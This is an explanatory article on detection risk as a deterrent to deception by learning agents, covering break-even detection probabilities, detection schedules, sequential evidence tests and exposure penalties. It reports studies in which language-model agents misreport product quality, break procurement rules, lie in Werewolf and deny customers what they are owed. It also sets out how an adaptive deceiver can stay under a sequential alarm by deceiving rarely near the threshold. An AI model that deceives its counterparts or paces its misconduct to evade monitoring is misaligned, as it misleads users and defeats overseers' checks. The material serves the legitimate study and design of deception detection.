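# Detection risk as a penalty on manipulation by learning agents

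## What it means for deception to carry a risk of detection

Detection risk is the chance that the target of a deception notices it. If the deceiver loses something when caught, this risk acts as a penalty on deception. Researchers build such penalties into games and simulated markets to find out when agents that learn from their own results will stay honest.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated marketplace in which a seller makes a high-quality product for 4 dollars or a low-quality one for 2, and may advertise either as high quality. A product advertised as high quality sells for 8 dollars, and the buyer cannot inspect it before paying. The seller therefore earns 4 dollars from an honest high-quality sale and 6 from a low-quality product advertised as high quality. The deceived buyer loses 4 dollars, because the low-quality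 product is worth only 4 to them. In one version of the market, the seller can attach a warrant, a guarantee backed by an 8-dollar deposit. If the buyer notices the shortfall and challenges the claim, the seller forfeits the deposit and loses 2 dollars overall. Whether misreporting under a warrant is profitable depends on how likely the buyer is to make that challenge.

### Deception, manipulation and learning

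Deception means causing another party, the counterpart, to hold a false belief because that belief benefits the deceiver. Manipulation is broader and means covertly steering another party's choices to one's own benefit. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation, such as "advertise everything as high quality". A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, such as the profit on a sale. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. If misreporting earns more reward than honesty in the situations the agent meets, training will tend to push its policy toward misreporting, even if nobody tells it to deceive.

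The formal definitions are stricter. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), an agent deceives a target if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the agent does not believe it. Since it is hard to say what a program believes or intends, the paper defines both by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true and would have acted differently had it known it was false. It intends an effect if it would have chosen another action had the effect already been in place.

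The paper's main example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. If the attacker holds off whenever it sees a defence, a weak defender scores 2 by defending and 1 by honestly retreating, so it defends and deceives the attacker into treating it as strong. A submarine whose honest message arrives garbled does not deceive, because it did not intend the false belief, and neither does a tennis umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call. Deception does not require lying. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which applies the same definition to algorithms, counts true but misleading statements and strategic omissions as deception, and a buyer who checks only for false statements would miss both.

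Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four properties that a definition of manipulation might use, without settling on one definition: incentive (the behaviour raises the reward in training), intent, covertness and harm. None of these requires a false belief. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can talk about recent crashes that really happened. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Covertness matters most for detection risk. In their account, a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. A counterpart that notices in time therefore triggers a penalty and also stops the influence from working as manipulation.

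### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent faces one choice between deceiving and being honest. Honesty pays V_H for certain. Deception pays V_S if it succeeds undetected and V_F if the counterpart detects it, with V_S greater than V_H and V_H greater than V_F. If p is the detection probability, the expected payoff of deception is

(1 − p) × V_S + p × V_F.

Setting this equal to V_H and solving for p gives the break-even detection probability:

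(V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

The numerator of the fraction is the payoff from undetected deception minus the payoff from honesty. The denominator is the payoff from undetected deception minus the payoff from being caught. An agent that maximises expected payoff deceives when the probability of detection is below the break-even value and is honest when the probability is above it.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) derive this threshold in *Epistemic Traps* and apply it to payoffs they also gave to language models in an experiment: 100 for undetected deception, −100 for detected deception and 10 for honesty. The break-even probability of detection is (100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 90/200 = 0.45. At a detection probability of 0.30, deception is worth 40 on average, four times as much as honesty. At 0.60, it is worth −20.

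A designer can lower the threshold by changing these payoffs. Changing the payoff on detection from −100 to −200 lowers it from 0.45 to 0.30. Raising the payoff of honesty from 10 to 40 has the same effect, so a reward for honesty can replace a much larger punishment. If detection left the deceiver with a payoff of zero, the threshold would be 0.90, and a deceiver caught four times out of five would still do better on average than an honest agent.

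For the seller under warrant, the payoffs are 6, −2 and 4, and the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25. Lei and colleagues derive this figure, which holds for a single sale. The threshold changes if we account for what else the seller could do with the money. Each seller has 18 dollars a round, enough to make nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. Nine undetected deceptions earn 54 dollars and nine detected ones lose 18, while four honest sales earn 16. If the budget has to cover only production and not the deposits, the break-even probability is 38/72, or about 0.53, more than double the per-sale figure. V_H therefore has to be the payoff from the best honest use of the same resources.

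Agents also do not always follow the rule. Lei and colleagues ran the market with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as both buyers and sellers. Without warrants, sellers lost nothing by misreporting, because buyers bought everything on offer regardless of the seller's ratings, so a profit-maximiser would have deceived every time. The models misreported about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13%. With warrants available, they misreported 14 of 462, or about 3%. The rule predicts a drop, although the measurement is rough because there were only five runs per condition. But the 13% rate without warrants is far below the predicted 100%, so something other than the payoffs was keeping most sales honest.

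### Probability and severity as two levers

The rule goes back to the economics of crime. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker's essay, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974), needs no special criminal motive, because offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction and U the person's utility function, the expected utility is

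p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

The state can set both the probability of detection, p, and the punishment, f. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, the formula reduces to Y − p × f, so only the product of p and f matters. In the standard case Y is 100 and f is 200, the distance from 100 down to −100, so the expected punishment at break-even is 0.45 × 200 = 90. A detection probability of 0.09 with a punishment of 1,000 also gives 90. Catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs little, so Becker concluded that when offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to lower the probability towards zero and raise the punishment to match.

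This equivalence fails when the agent cares about risk. The table compares three penalties that all give deception an expected payoff of 10, the same as honesty. The last two columns give the certain payoff that each agent would accept in place of the gamble. The risk-averse agent's utility for a payoff x is −e^(−x/200), and the risk-seeking agent's is e^(x/200).

| Detection probability | Payoff if detected | Expected payoff | Worth to a risk-averse agent | Worth to a risk-seeking agent |
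|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.45 | −100 | 10 | −15 | 33 |
| 0.09 | −900 | 10 | −432 | 81 |

Rare, severe punishment strongly deters the risk-averse agent but has little effect on the risk-seeking one. With the standard payoffs, the break-even probability moves from 0.45 to about 0.33 for the risk-averse agent and about 0.57 for the risk-seeking one. Becker showed more generally that increasing severity by a given percentage deters a risk-averse person more than increasing probability by the same percentage, and that the reverse is true for a risk-seeking person. This is because a risk-averse person feels each further unit of loss more than the last, so additions to an already heavy punishment matter most.

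A standard reinforcement learning agent is trained to maximize expected total reward, so it is risk-neutral in its reward. In theory, a designer can therefore freely trade the probability of detection against the size of the penalty.

People seem to respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. Becker noted that judges widely held this view, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites later deterrence research that supports it. Becker inferred that offenders must be risk-seekers, but this depends on what counts as the punishment. In the standard case, the 200 that a detected deceiver loses could consist of a forfeited gain of 100 and a fine of 100. Raising the detection probability by 1% lowers the expected payoff of deception by 0.9, while raising the fine by 1% lowers it by only 0.45. Someone who counted only the fine as punishment would therefore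 find that detection deters more, even if every offender were risk-neutral.

Severe penalties also do harm that the simple model leaves out. A high fine with a low probability exposes risk-averse people to extra risk, which can outweigh the savings on enforcement, as *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* explains in its entry on public enforcement of law (2008). Severe penalties also make false accusations more harmful. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) considers people who game an automated decision, and holds the product of detection probability and penalty at the level that just deters them. A private firm then picks the highest penalty allowed and the least detection, because audits cost money and produce errors. If the harm to the wrongly accused is also counted, and grows faster than the penalty, the best penalty can be below the maximum. In the paper's worked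 case, where that harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty does not depend on the gain from cheating, so a larger gain calls for more detection at the same penalty.

Language models fit Becker's account only in part. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models the job of a purchasing assistant under a rule that favoured certified suppliers. The cheapest uncertified supplier cost 2,400 dollars less than the cheapest certified one. A fine of 2,400 dollars therefore only cancels that saving, even if detection is certain. A fine of 7,200 dollars deters a risk-neutral buyer if the probability of detection is above a third. When the rule was worded as a command and no fine was mentioned, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. Compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that a 2,400-dollar fine was possible but unlikely, and returned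 to 100% with a likely fine of 7,200 dollars.

The recovery in compliance fits deterrence, but the fall does not seem to, because adding a penalty cannot make an offence more attractive in Becker's model. Okamoto and colleagues compare the fall to a study of day-care centres, where a fine for late pickups made parents come late more often, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. A simpler possible explanation is that a model given a bare command may act as if enforcement were harsher than the prompt later describes. The experiment raised probability and severity together, so it cannot show which restored compliance.

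There is some evidence that models weigh severity more heavily than probability, at least when deciding whether to check for hazards before acting. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 made such checks in 15% of cases when the possible harm was negligible and in 89% when it was high. Changing the stated probability moved the rate by at most 21 percentage points for any model tested. Checking for a hazard is a different decision from risking exposure, so these results are only weak evidence of how the same models would treat a threat of detection.

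### What a one-step rule leaves open

The break-even rule covers a single act with a known, fixed probability of detection, but most deception worth worrying about is repeated. At a constant detection probability of 0.30, a single deception is worth the risk under the standard payoffs. Over five independent deceptions, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.83. If the first detection ends all further dealings, the agent has to weigh the gain from each deception against everything it might still earn. The probability of detection may also rise with each act as the counterpart grows suspicious.

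The rule takes the probability of detection, p, as given, but a learning agent has to estimate it from what it reads or experiences. As Xu and colleagues point out, an agent that never deceives gathers no evidence about the risk of deceiving. If it overestimates that risk, it can stay honest indefinitely, because nothing in its experience would correct the error.

Finally, the detection probability can change as the counterpart reacts to the deceiver's behavior. In the market of Lei and colleagues, a challenge costs the buyer 1 dollar and recovers 8 if the claim was false, so an unsure buyer expects to gain by challenging whenever the chance of misreporting seems higher than one in eight. If sellers become honest enough that the chance falls below one in eight, challenging loses money on average. If buyers then stop challenging, the detection probability drops and misreporting becomes profitable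 again.

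## How the chance of being noticed grows

A detection schedule is the rule that sets the probability of detecting the next deception, based on the history of play. For a single deception, the schedule is just one probability. Over a series, the order of the risks also matters, because if most of the risk comes late, the deceiver can collect several gains first.

### From one act to a series

Let h_n be the detection probability of a deception that follows n earlier ones, given that the counterpart noticed none of them. The deceiver escapes this act with probability 1 − h_n, and escapes a whole series with a probability equal to the product of these terms. The cumulative detection probability after N deceptions is therefore

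1 − (1 − h_0) × (1 − h_1) × … × (1 − h_(N−1)).

Under the schedule h_n = 0.05 + 0.10n, the first four acts have detection probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. The chance of escaping detection on all four is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.39, so the cumulative probability of detection is 0.61. A constant probability of 0.20, the average of those four, gives 1 − 0.8^4 = 0.59.

| Deception | Rising: this act | Rising: cumulative | Constant 0.20: cumulative |
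|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The total chance of detection after four acts is nearly the same under both schedules, but the timing differs. If detection ends the series, a deceiver who plans four acts completes an average of 2.8 under the rising schedule and 2.4 under the constant one. Detection is most likely at the fourth act under the rising schedule and at the first under the constant one. An agent that deceives once or twice and stops is therefore less likely to be caught under the rising schedule.

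### Constant and linear schedules

The constant schedule, h_n = p, suits a counterpart that keeps no record, a deceiver that meets a new victim each time, or detection by accident. Xu and colleagues use it in their model of deception, and *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) uses it for one of its ways of catching a liar. In that simulation, agents talk in pairs about how honest some agent is, and each tries to appear honest to the others. Most agents "blush" in 10% of their lies, and the listener then knows for certain that the statement was false. The risk is the same for every lie, but the chance of at least one blush rises to 65% over ten lies and 90% over 22.

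The simplest rising schedule is linear with a cap, h_n = min(c, a + bn), where a is the risk of the first deception, b is the risk each further one adds, and c is the cap. The cap is needed because the schedule in the table would otherwise pass 1 at the eleventh act. A cap below 1 also allows for a counterpart that never becomes perfect at spotting the deception.

The usual reason for making the chance of detection rise linearly is that people learn to recognize a trick by encountering it. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) starts from the observation that people stop falling for a deceptive strategy after facing it several times. Its agent can switch between three deceptive trajectories and an honest, optimal one. Ideally, the agent's next choice would depend on everything it had done before, but a model that tracks the full history grows with every interaction and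 soon becomes unworkable. A linear schedule avoids this by keeping only a count of past deceptions. Each trick should have its own count, because a deceiver that switches tricks may face someone with little experience of the new one.

A similar shape appears when a counterpart ignores the first sign of trouble and reacts to the second. Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Suspicion Adds Up*, model an employer that plants honeypots, which are decoy resources that nobody needs for normal work. The employer flags an employee who touches decoys K times within a monitoring period. If contacts arrive at a constant average rate r, the chance of a flag by time T is

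1 − e^(−rT) for K = 1, and 1 − e^(−rT) × (1 + rT) for K = 2.

With an average of one contact a week, the chance of a flag after one week is 63% if a single contact is enough and 26% if the employer waits for two (K = 2). After four weeks, the chances are 98% and 91%. For K = 2, the momentary risk to an employee not yet flagged at time T is r²T/(1 + rT). This risk starts at zero, at first grows almost in proportion to time, and then levels off at r, so counting signs produces a roughly linear schedule with a cap.

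Waiting for a second contact with a decoy before flagging anyone protects innocent employees, who sometimes stumble on decoys too. In an illustrative scenario from Mehrani and colleagues, four decoys and a threshold of two contacts catch 96% of malicious insiders and wrongly flag 17% of innocent employees. If innocent employees come across new decoys twice as often, the false positive rate rises to 42%. If nothing else changes, a threshold of three catches fewer malicious insiders and flags fewer innocent employees. But an employer that insists on catching 99% of malicious insiders may then have to add decoys or monitor for longer, which can raise the false positive rate. In one such comparison, it was 22% with a threshold of three and 14% with a threshold of two.

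### Suspicion that builds up and fades

A count never goes down, while real suspicion often does. A schedule can allow for this by storing a suspicion level S that shrinks by a constant factor each round and grows with each new sign:

S_new = ρ × S_old + s, with h = min(c, a + b × S).

Here s is the strength of the latest sign and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of old suspicion that survives a round. If ρ is 0.8 and a deception adds 1 every round, suspicion climbs and levels off near 5. Three honest rounds then cut suspicion by about half, since 0.8^3 ≈ 0.51. The schedule therefore penalises deceptions close together much more than the same number spread over a long time.

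*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this rule to track suspicion among language models playing Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority of Werewolves lies to the other players. After each statement, every listener rates how deceptive it seems from 0 to 1, and the new suspicion is 0.7 times this rating plus 0.3 times the old suspicion. If suspicion starts at 0.2, one statement rated 0.9 raises it to 0.69, and two more statements rated 0.2 each lower it to 0.24.

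This score is an average, so repetition alone cannot raise it. A hundred statements each rated 60% suspicious leave the score at 60%. Still, across 100 games, suspicion of the Werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% at the end, while suspicion of ordinary Villagers stayed near 45%. The score gives little weight to old ratings, so most of the rise probably came from listeners rating later statements as more suspicious.

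The study by Agarwal and colleagues is fairly weak evidence that repeated lying becomes riskier. Listeners judged individual statements correctly only 52% of the time, measured against the speakers' own reports, and the Werewolves won 70 of the games. In the study's averages by role, the Doctor, who is on the Villagers' side, attracts more suspicion than the Werewolves (61% against 53%). This is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that suspicion of the Doctor stayed near 45% throughout.

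### Why evidence adds up

The chance of being noticed can rise even if the counterpart does not become warier, as long as each deception leaves a little evidence and the counterpart keeps adding it up.

Suppose a product breaks early in 30% of deceptive sales and 10% of honest ones. After each sale, a buyer divides the probability of the outcome if the seller is deceptive by its probability if the seller is honest, takes the logarithm, and adds the result, called the log-likelihood ratio, to a running total. An early breakage adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10, and a product that doesn't break early adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. The buyer concludes that the seller is deceptive when the total reaches ln(1/α), where α is the false positive rate the buyer will tolerate.

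The statistician Abraham Wald introduced tests of this kind in 1945. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on them and states that the chance of ever accusing an honest party stays at or below α no matter when the auditor stops, which makes the tests useful for continuous monitoring.

With α at 0.05, the buyer's threshold is 3.00. Two breakages add only 2.20, so the first two deceptions carry no risk. The chance that the buyer has detected a seller who deceives every time is 8% after four sales, 28% after ten and 62% after twenty. For a seller not yet detected, the average risk per sale is about 2% over the first four sales, 4% over the next six and 6% over the ten after that. Each sale produces the same kind of evidence, but the risk rises because new evidence adds to what the buyer has already collected. In a very long series, the risk falls back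 toward 3% per sale, because the remaining sellers are mostly those whose records look innocent by luck.

The speed of detection depends on how different deceptive and honest behaviour look to the counterpart. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per act when the agent is in fact deceiving:

D = 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.154.

Each deceptive sale raises the buyer's total by 0.154 on average, so reaching the threshold of 3.00 takes about 20 sales. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the threshold to 4.61 and the number of sales needed to about 30. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses the same divergence to measure how visibly an agent departs from the policy that a supervisor prescribed. In *Deception in Supervisory Control* (2019), the supervisor chooses the prescribed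 policy to make even the stealthiest useful departure as visible as possible.

A counterpart can also wait and review a long series of acts at once. At a fixed false positive rate, the chance of missing a consistent deceiver then falls roughly as e^(−nD′), where n is the number of acts. D′ is the divergence in the reverse direction, which is the average evidence for honesty that an honest act provides. In the example, D′ is 0.116, so every ten additional sales divide the chance of a miss by about three.

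Subtle deception takes far longer to detect. If deceptive sales led to breakage 20% of the time instead of 30%, the gap from honest sales would halve, but D would fall from 0.154 to 0.044 and the average wait would grow from 20 sales to about 67. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a similar result without assuming that the observer knows how the deviating player behaves. Their test looks for departures from equilibrium, meaning play in which some player could have earned more by acting differently. If that missed gain averages at least η per round, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected number of rounds before detection is at most

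12 × [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln 1.5] / η²,

where b is the total number of actions available to all players, divided by α. For two players with two actions each and a false positive rate of 5%, this bound is about 530 rounds when η is 0.4 and 2,300 when it is 0.2. The test has a limitation that matters for deception. If deceiving is a player's best response and the others are also playing their best responses, play is in equilibrium and the test has nothing to find.

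### When acts are not independent

These calculations assume that each act gives the counterpart an independent chance to notice. Gauthier and colleagues assume that play in every round comes from the same distribution, independently of earlier rounds, and Mehrani and colleagues assume that contacts with different decoys are independent.

Suppose one counterpart in five understands a certain trick and always spots it, while the other four never do. A researcher who tests the trick once on many people will measure a detection probability of 0.20. If the trick is used four times against the same person, multiplying the chances of escape implies a 0.59 chance of detection. The true figure is still 0.20, because anyone fooled the first time will be fooled again. The cumulative formula is correct, but it needs the probability of detecting each act given that the earlier ones escaped, which here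 is 0.20 for the first use and zero after that. The same problem arises when a buyer checks ten false claims against the same unreliable source.

A long honest record can also delay detection by lowering the running total. In the buyer example, 100 honest sales lower the total by 11.6 on average. A seller who then begins to deceive could expect to make about 95 deceptive sales before the buyer noticed, instead of 20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* addresses failures that emerge late by adding changepoint detection, which combines tests that start at different times so that earlier good behaviour does not cancel new evidence.

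If signs depend on each other in a known way, the counterpart can divide the probability of the whole history under deception by its probability under honesty, instead of multiplying separate terms. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for detecting when an AI agent's attempt at a task is going wrong, takes this approach. The ratio grows faster on average than any other valid measure of evidence if both probabilities are right, but in practice the counterpart has to estimate them.

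The hardest case is a deceiver that watches the evidence and adapts, for example by behaving well whenever the total comes near the threshold. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) bounds what such an opponent can achieve against a sequential alarm. Over H rounds, the expected number of extra failures it can cause before the alarm sounds is at most

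(p_0 − p_clean) × H + √(½ × H × ln(H/α)) + 1,

leaving aside a small correction inside the square root. Here p_clean is the normal failure rate and p_0 is the rate that the alarm tolerates. If the two are equal and α is 0.05, the limit is about 71 extra failures in 1,000 rounds and 248 in 10,000. An adaptive deceiver may thus be able to continue indefinitely, but it has to deceive more and more rarely. Any slack between p_0 and p_clean is more valuable to it in the long run: a tolerance one percentage point above the normal rate allows another 100 failures in 10,000 rounds, and this part grows in direct proportion to H.

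### A limit that nobody can pass unnoticed

Some claims are certain to be detected because no honest person could make them. The chance of detection h is then p for claims up to a limit L and jumps to 1 for claims above it. Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024) study such a jump in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, using a model that resembles college admissions. An applicant's score x, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their profile matches the ideal one, and the applicant is admitted once x reaches a threshold θ. Honest applicants choose an effort between 0 and 1 and improve gradually, while manipulators report a rising score without improving.

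From a score of x, an honest applicant who makes the greatest possible effort reaches

x_max = [(x^(−2) − 1)/4 + 1]^(−1/2)

in the next round. A higher score proves manipulation, and an applicant whom the school catches can never gain admission. Someone who starts at 0.60 can therefore report at most 0.83 in the next round, then 0.95, 0.99 and so on. Below the limit, the model treats the risk as the same for large and small exaggerations. Manipulators lose nothing by going right up to the limit, and they gain earlier admission, so they copy the path of an honest applicant at full effort.

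The cliff alone slows manipulation but does not prevent it. Whether anyone manipulates depends on P, the cumulative probability of detection over the whole application for applicants who stay within the limit. Xie and colleagues set the cost of manipulation equal to the distance between the starting score and the threshold, and prove that if the threshold is high enough, nobody manipulates once P exceeds a certain value. Below that value, manipulation appeals to applicants in a middle band. Those far from the threshold would have to fake too much, while those close to it can get in honestly with little effort and have no reason to risk exclusion.

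Applicants manipulate from a narrower range of starting points as the detection probability P rises. With a threshold of 0.995 and a reward that loses about 9% of its value per round of delay, applicants who start between 0.36 and 0.995 manipulate if detection is impossible. At P = 0.5, only those who start between 0.80 and 0.97 do. When the threshold is 0.953 and the reward loses about 1% per round, P = 0.1 is enough to stop all manipulation. Impatience makes manipulation attractive because faking progress at the maximum speed takes no effort.

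Manipulators tend to go right up to the limit because the risk of detection is constant below it. If larger exaggerations were riskier, some manipulators would stop short. In the model, honest applicants who choose their effort optimally always choose less than the maximum. A reported score that improves at exactly the maximum speed could therefore only come from a manipulator, but the model's decision-maker does not use this clue.

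### Detection that depends on the size of the lie

Enßlin and colleagues replace the cliff with a gradual slope. A lie in their reputation game has to be large enough to change the listener's mind and small enough to pass. The listener measures the surprise of a message, meaning how far it diverges from what the listener already believes, and divides it by a personal scale of typical surprises to get a number S. The listener assumes that honest statements mostly have low S, with a density of e^(−S), and that lies are usually larger, with a density of (S²/2) × e^(−S). The ratio of the two is S²/2. If R is the speaker's reputation, the probability the listener assigns to honesty before hearing the message, then the credibility of the message is

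1 / [1 + (S²/2) × (1/R − 1)],

leaving aside blushes and confessions. One minus this value is the probability that the listener assigns to a lie.

| Surprise S | Credibility at reputation 0.1 | At reputation 0.5 | At reputation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

If the effect of a message were its surprise multiplied by its credibility, the most effective lie would be one that the listener gives even odds of being true. That lie would have a surprise of 0.47 for a speaker with a reputation of 0.1 and 4.2 for one with a reputation of 0.9, so the trusted speaker could tell a lie about nine times as surprising. The liars in the simulation are more cautious. They start from what they think the listener believes and shift it in the direction they want, by an amount that resembles the surprise of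 an honest statement, scaled down to 30%.

Judging honesty by how surprising a statement is also penalises people who tell unwelcome truths. In 100 simulated games with three agents, the most honest agent told the truth 97% of the time but had an average reputation of only about 0.65. It repeatedly contradicted what the others believed, and they often took this as a sign of lying.

Under this kind of detection, repetition can even make lying safer, because listeners set their scale of typical surprise from the last ten surprising messages they received. Enßlin and colleagues had one agent repeatedly claim, without ever blushing, to be almost perfectly honest. Listeners with low or moderate trust in the agent at first became more suspicious. After five rounds, the extreme claims had begun to raise these listeners' scales, so the same claim looked less like a lie and their trust in the agent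 rose. It rose most in the listener who had been the most sceptical, because the claims had surprised that listener most and raised its scale furthest. Trust fell again only once the message contained nothing new.

Contact with honest agents gave some protection, since ordinary messages keep the scale down. When the three listeners compared their opinions after each round, two of them learned to trust each other and to distrust both the propagandist and the third listener. The third listener ended up believing the propaganda more than it had when all three were isolated.

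## Building the exposure penalty into a game

A detection schedule deters a deceiver only if the deceiver loses something when detected. The exposure penalty is the total of what the deceiver loses when the counterpart notices, which can include a fine, the forfeited gain, future trust or the rest of the game. The simplest version of the game needs only one learning agent. The environment (the program that runs the game) keeps the suspicion score and randomly determines whether the counterpart notices.

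### One round, step by step

1. The agent observes the state of the game and acts. The environment labels the act honest or deceptive.
2. The environment updates suspicion. Old suspicion fades by a constant factor, and a deception adds to it.
3. The environment makes a random draw. The counterpart flags a deceptive act with the probability that the schedule gives, and an honest act with the false positive rate.
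4. The agent receives its reward, minus the exposure penalty if the counterpart flagged the act.
5. The environment sets the next state. The game continues or ends, and suspicion carries over or returns to zero.

Suppose the base risk is 0.05, a deception adds one unit of suspicion, each unit adds 0.10 to the risk, and 80% of suspicion survives a round. The first deception carries a risk of 0.05, and a second in the next round carries 0.15. If the agent is honest for a round in between, suspicion fades to 0.8 and the second deception carries a risk of 0.13. These figures use the suspicion level from before the current act. If the draw uses the updated level instead, the act counts towards its own risk, and the first deception carries 0.15.

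The label in step 1 is often the hardest part to program, and many tests of AI agents have no such label. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that a benchmark which scores only task success gives a failed run the same score whether the agent admits the failure or falsely claims success. The paper's remedy is to grade the run again and compare the result with the agent's final report. This can show that the report was false, but not that the agent knew it was. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this with KnownLieBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents are under pressure to deny customers what they are owed. The model answers a neutral question about the customer's rights before each conversation, and the benchmark scores the conversation for deception only if the answer is correct.

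### What the deceiver loses

A fine is the easiest penalty to adjust, because its size does not depend on the gain or on the time left in the game. Forfeiture takes back what the deception earned, so it scales with the gain, but on its own it deters weakly. In *A Model for Tax Evasion with Some Realistic Properties* (2015), an audited taxpayer repays all the tax evaded so far, plus a proportional penalty. The loss from being caught therefore grows with every deception, even if the detection probability stays constant. With a gain of 100 and a fine of 100 per deception, a deceiver caught on the fifth act would end at −500, compared with +300 if the penalty covered only that act. The paper also notes that the authority may be unable to recover money the evader has already spent.

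Exposure can also end the game. In the "sudden death" version of a laboratory game by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (2002, *An Experimental Bribery Game*), corrupt pairs of players faced a small chance of exclusion without any payment, and this threat significantly reduced corruption. But ending the game is a weak penalty when it is nearly over. When Lei and colleagues asked the sellers in their simulated market about their plans, every seller in the version without warrants planned to exploit the final rounds. Most of their sales were still honest, so their stated plans are a poor guide to how often they deceived.

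Lost trust works through later rounds. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulate a marketplace where language models write product listings and may invent attributes. The platform never learns which claims are true and sees only complaints. It keeps a reputation r between 0 and 1 for each seller and updates it every round:

r_new = r + (recovery rate) × (1 − r) − penalty.

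Sellers with a high reputation sell more, and the buyers they mislead are less likely to complain. A penalty proportional to complaints would be most lenient towards the sellers who reach the most buyers. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty by 1 + 3.6r, where r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, which makes it 4.6 times as severe at full reputation as at zero.

### Delay and forgiveness

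A learning agent usually discounts later rewards, so a late penalty counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty that arrives 50 steps after the deception has 0.99^50, or 61%, of the weight of an immediate one. A designer would have to make it 1.65 times as large to compensate. Delay also makes it harder for the agent to tell which act caused the loss. The market of Lei and colleagues has such a delay because ratings become public only after a lag.

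The designer also has to decide how long suspicion lasts after a detection. If it returns to zero at once, the next deception is as safe as the first, and each detection brings only a one-time penalty. *Analysing tax evasion dynamics via the Ising model* (2008) simulates a fixed term, in which taxpayers caught evading must stay honest for a set number of periods. With a 90% chance of audit and a term of 50 periods, evasion almost disappears within a few periods, then jumps back when the large group caught at the start becomes free to evade again all at once. At a more realistic audit probability of 5%, evasion settles at 21% with a term of 50 periods and 39% with a term of 10.

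A penalty can also be permanent. In the experiment in *The Impact of Risk Perception and Risk Attitudes on Corrupt Behavior* (2013), an official who takes a bribe earns more now but risks an audit that leaves them with a much lower income in every later period. Permanent suspicion heavily penalizes honest agents that the counterpart flags by mistake, and it gives agents a reason to start again under a new name. In the market without warrants, Lei and colleagues found signs that agents intended to do this in 63% of their probes.

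KnownLieBench falls between these extremes. The simulated customer's trust, t, ranges from 0 to 1, and a detected lie lowers it by 0.10 + 0.45t. One detected lie therefore takes a customer from 0.85 to 0.37. Getting back to 0.85 takes more than 20 uneventful honest rounds, or 10 rounds in which the agent also tells the customer what they are owed. Since a series has only 14 cases, a detected lie often does lasting damage.

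Under this rule, an agent that has lost all trust can begin to regain it only by telling a lie that goes undetected. Honest rounds raise trust in proportion to t(1 − t), which is zero when trust is zero, while an undetected lie always adds 0.01. In the benchmark, 13 of the 18 models ended with zero trust when the prompt told them to lie to a customer whose initial trust was 0.20.

### Whether the agent can see suspicion

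If the agent can observe the suspicion level along with the rest of the state, it has the information it needs to predict its risk. The game is then a Markov decision process, meaning that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. If suspicion is hidden, the game is partially observed, and an agent without memory can learn only the average risk.

Suppose the standard payoffs apply and outside events make the detection probability 0.15 in half of the rounds and 0.65 in the other half. An agent that can tell the rounds apart deceives only in the safer ones, where deception yields 70 on average, and it earns an average of 40 a round across all rounds. If the agent can't tell them apart, it faces an average risk of 0.40, which is below the break-even probability of 0.45, so it deceives in every round and earns an average of 20.

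Hiding suspicion has the opposite effect if the higher risk is 0.85 instead of 0.65. The average risk is then 0.50, so the agent that cannot see suspicion stays honest in every round, while the informed agent still deceives in half of them. Whether hiding suspicion reduces deception thus depends on whether the average risk is above the break-even point.

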